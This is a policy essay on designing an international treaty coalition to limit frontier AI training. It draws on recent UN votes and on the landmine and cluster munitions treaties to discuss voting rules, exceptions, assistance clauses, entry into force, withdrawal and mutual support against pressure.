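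The Russian site CNews reported that at the Security Council in September, the United States again opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's position sounds more promising for a coalition, but China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, which is a reason to see the wording of any AI restrictions it proposes before judging its position.

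A principle that the United States and China have both accepted may not keep both countries' support in a wider forum. The red lines campaign cites their 2024 agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons. A year later, the United States and Russia opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which a General Assembly committee approved by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government can vote against a resolution and still keep to the principle, but the vote suggests that a promise between two presidents doesn't reliably predict what their diplomats will sign.

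In September 2026 the United States added two arrangements of its own. After Trump met Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing, and no court can enforce it.

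Washington had reasons to want both the accord and the dialogue even with no coalition in prospect. Still, the accord resembles a substitute policy, and the dialogue resembles the private talks among the five nuclear powers. An ally that would rather not sign a treaty can now say that the countries and companies that matter are already dealing with the problem.

The late-November vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee is harder to classify. Russia had drafted the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian accounts, including Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42 abstentions. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the total to 183, the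 same as for another text the committee voted on.

The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it would limit what anyone builds. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union also objected, saying that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process prematurely. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to TASS.

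The vote split the states that a coalition would need, rather than setting the leading developers against everyone else. Norway voted against the draft and Mexico for it, although the two had written the softer cluster munitions text together in 2011. Nine months before the vote, governments on both sides had approved the scientific panel that the draft ostensibly supports. Who sponsors a text evidently matters a good deal, so a coalition that wants both Norway and Brazil should probably not let Russia write the first draft.

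### Voting rules and exceptions

The Oslo rules are the obvious model for negotiating limits on AI, because they kept a few reluctant states from blocking the text. Rules that allow such blocking are likely to lead to failures like the one in November, when talks on autonomous weapons ended without a firm mandate.

An AI treaty also needs a good rule for changing its limits after it takes effect. A definition of a cluster munition can last for decades, but a fixed limit on training, such as 10^24 calculations, would permit more dangerous systems every year as training methods improve. MIRI's draft lets a technical body change the limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, for 30 days unless the council objects. A larger coalition could use this rule if overturning a change required a two-thirds vote. If one member could overturn a change, the coalition would have the same problem as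 the CCW, where consensus rules let any member block a decision.

The American demands of 1997 suggest that the worst kind of exception is one that redefines what is banned in a way that anyone can use indefinitely. An exception for "defensive" AI would be as bad as the proposal to allow antipersonnel mines "near" an antitank mine, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them.

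Still, a coalition limiting AI development should be willing to concede more than the Oslo conference did, because most of the risk from AI seems to come from the likely holdouts, which was not true of landmines. Suppose, for illustration, that companies in the United States and China each create 45% of the risk, and companies elsewhere create 10%. Even a perfect treaty without the two powers would remove only 10% of the risk. A treaty that included one of them, but let it continue a third of its risky work for five years, would remove 40% from the start (30% from that country and 10% from the rest of the world), provided that the other power didn't expand to fill the gap.

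A major power could win an exception and then not join the treaty, leaving everyone else with a weaker text. Negotiators could prevent this by making the exception lapse unless the state that asked for it ratifies by a fixed date.

### A ministry that runs on an outsider's models

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models above a set limit and bans helping anyone else do so. One member's health ministry and armed forces rely on models from an American company that still trains above the limit. A lawyer could argue that every subscription payment assists the banned training.

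A coalition member might want a clause modelled on Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows military cooperation with states outside the treaty that might engage in activities it bans. The new clause would also have to cover cooperation by civilian ministries. If the drafters kept the rest of the wording, the dispute over whether Article 21 permits assistance with banned activities would carry over to the new clause.

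| What the member does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using a model trained before the treaty | Lawful | Lawful |
| Pays for a new model trained above the limit | Unclear | Lawful |
| Supplies military data to train the next model | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Orders a model above the limit, but the company decides whether to train it | Unlawful | Lawful, if the clause lists everything it forbids |

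Payment is the hardest case. If a member pays $100 million a year for subscriptions from a company with revenue of $50 billion, it provides 0.2 per cent of the company's income, and cancelling would not stop any training run. If 60 members pay the same amount, they provide 12 per cent, which might well affect the company's plans. A staff officer who sends target coordinates helps with one identifiable strike, whereas each government that pays for subscriptions can truthfully say that its own contribution made no difference.

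Members of the cluster munitions treaty gave up the weapon themselves. This member of an AI coalition would have the further problem that its own soldiers and doctors used models produced by the banned activity every day. They might start using them without anyone deciding that they should, because a supplier can retire an old model and move its customers to a newer one.

A better clause would let members keep models already in service and buy new ones for a limited period, perhaps three years. It would forbid them to supply training data or order a model above the limit, and state that the ban on assistance otherwise still applies. Soldiers in an allied headquarters would need protection for incidental use of newer systems. Members would also need contracts that let them keep an older version or a copy they can run themselves. The duty to discourage outsiders might have more effect than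 it does for cluster munitions, because large customers can ask the supplier to stay below the limit when they renew their contracts.

By contrast, the middle-power proposal's restrictions on imported AI services could force the ministry to change supplier. That would put more pressure on the company, but the member's own hospitals would be affected first. Few governments are likely to agree to this before they have a replacement.

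### Entry into force and withdrawal

The landmine ban took effect after 40 ratifications, the cluster munitions ban after 30 and the nuclear ban after 50. A threshold based on the number of countries makes sense for a rule that each country can follow alone. Trade restrictions need economic weight, so the agreement in the middle-power proposal would take effect only once members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population.

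Population would probably be the harder condition. The European Union has somewhat less than a fifth of world GDP but under 6 per cent of the world's people. India alone would more than make up the missing population, but it has joined none of the three weapons bans. Without India, the coalition would need several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. The coalition could bring bans on particular uses into force after 30 or 40 ratifications and keep the higher threshold for trade measures. Neither step should depend on ratification by named states, a requirement that has kept the 1996 nuclear test ban from entering into force.

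Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months handing over its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. If it then pursued superintelligence, it would still be subject to "Protective Actions" under Article XV. A coalition led by the United States and China could perhaps enforce this, but one led by Brazil and Austria could not make Germany disable its data centres, and Germany might refuse to join on such terms.

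The landmine treaty, which five European countries recently left, may make withdrawal too easy by requiring only six months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A government that grows nervous in the fourth year of a five-year treaty may wait for the review rather than leave. But outsiders would also know the date, and could tell wavering members that the limits may soon be relaxed.

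### Mutual support against pressure

A leading developer state can press coalition members one at a time, using tariffs or access to chips, and offer early defectors a good deal. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a country and it would lose 12 from American retaliation. It leaves if it bears that loss alone, but if 20 members share the loss equally, each loses 0.6 and the country can stay. Sharing doesn't help if Washington retaliates against all 20, because each then loses 12. But Washington would lose far more sales and goodwill that way, so a coalition should worry most about selective pressure, which sharing can defeat.

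The middle-power proposal has all members impose penalties at the same moment, so that no single country attracts the whole response. Members would still need resources to share, such as replacement models and spare computing capacity for a country that had lost access. A common tariff response would make punishing that country more expensive. The countries best able to provide this help, such as Japan and the Netherlands, also have the most to lose in a quarrel with Washington. Heavy penalties for defectors might hold the group together, but they would make cautious governments slower to join.

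Requiring members to tell one another about any threat would be less burdensome. The cluster munitions cables suggest that pressure on an ally works best in private, and a government that has to report a threat can't quietly give in to it.
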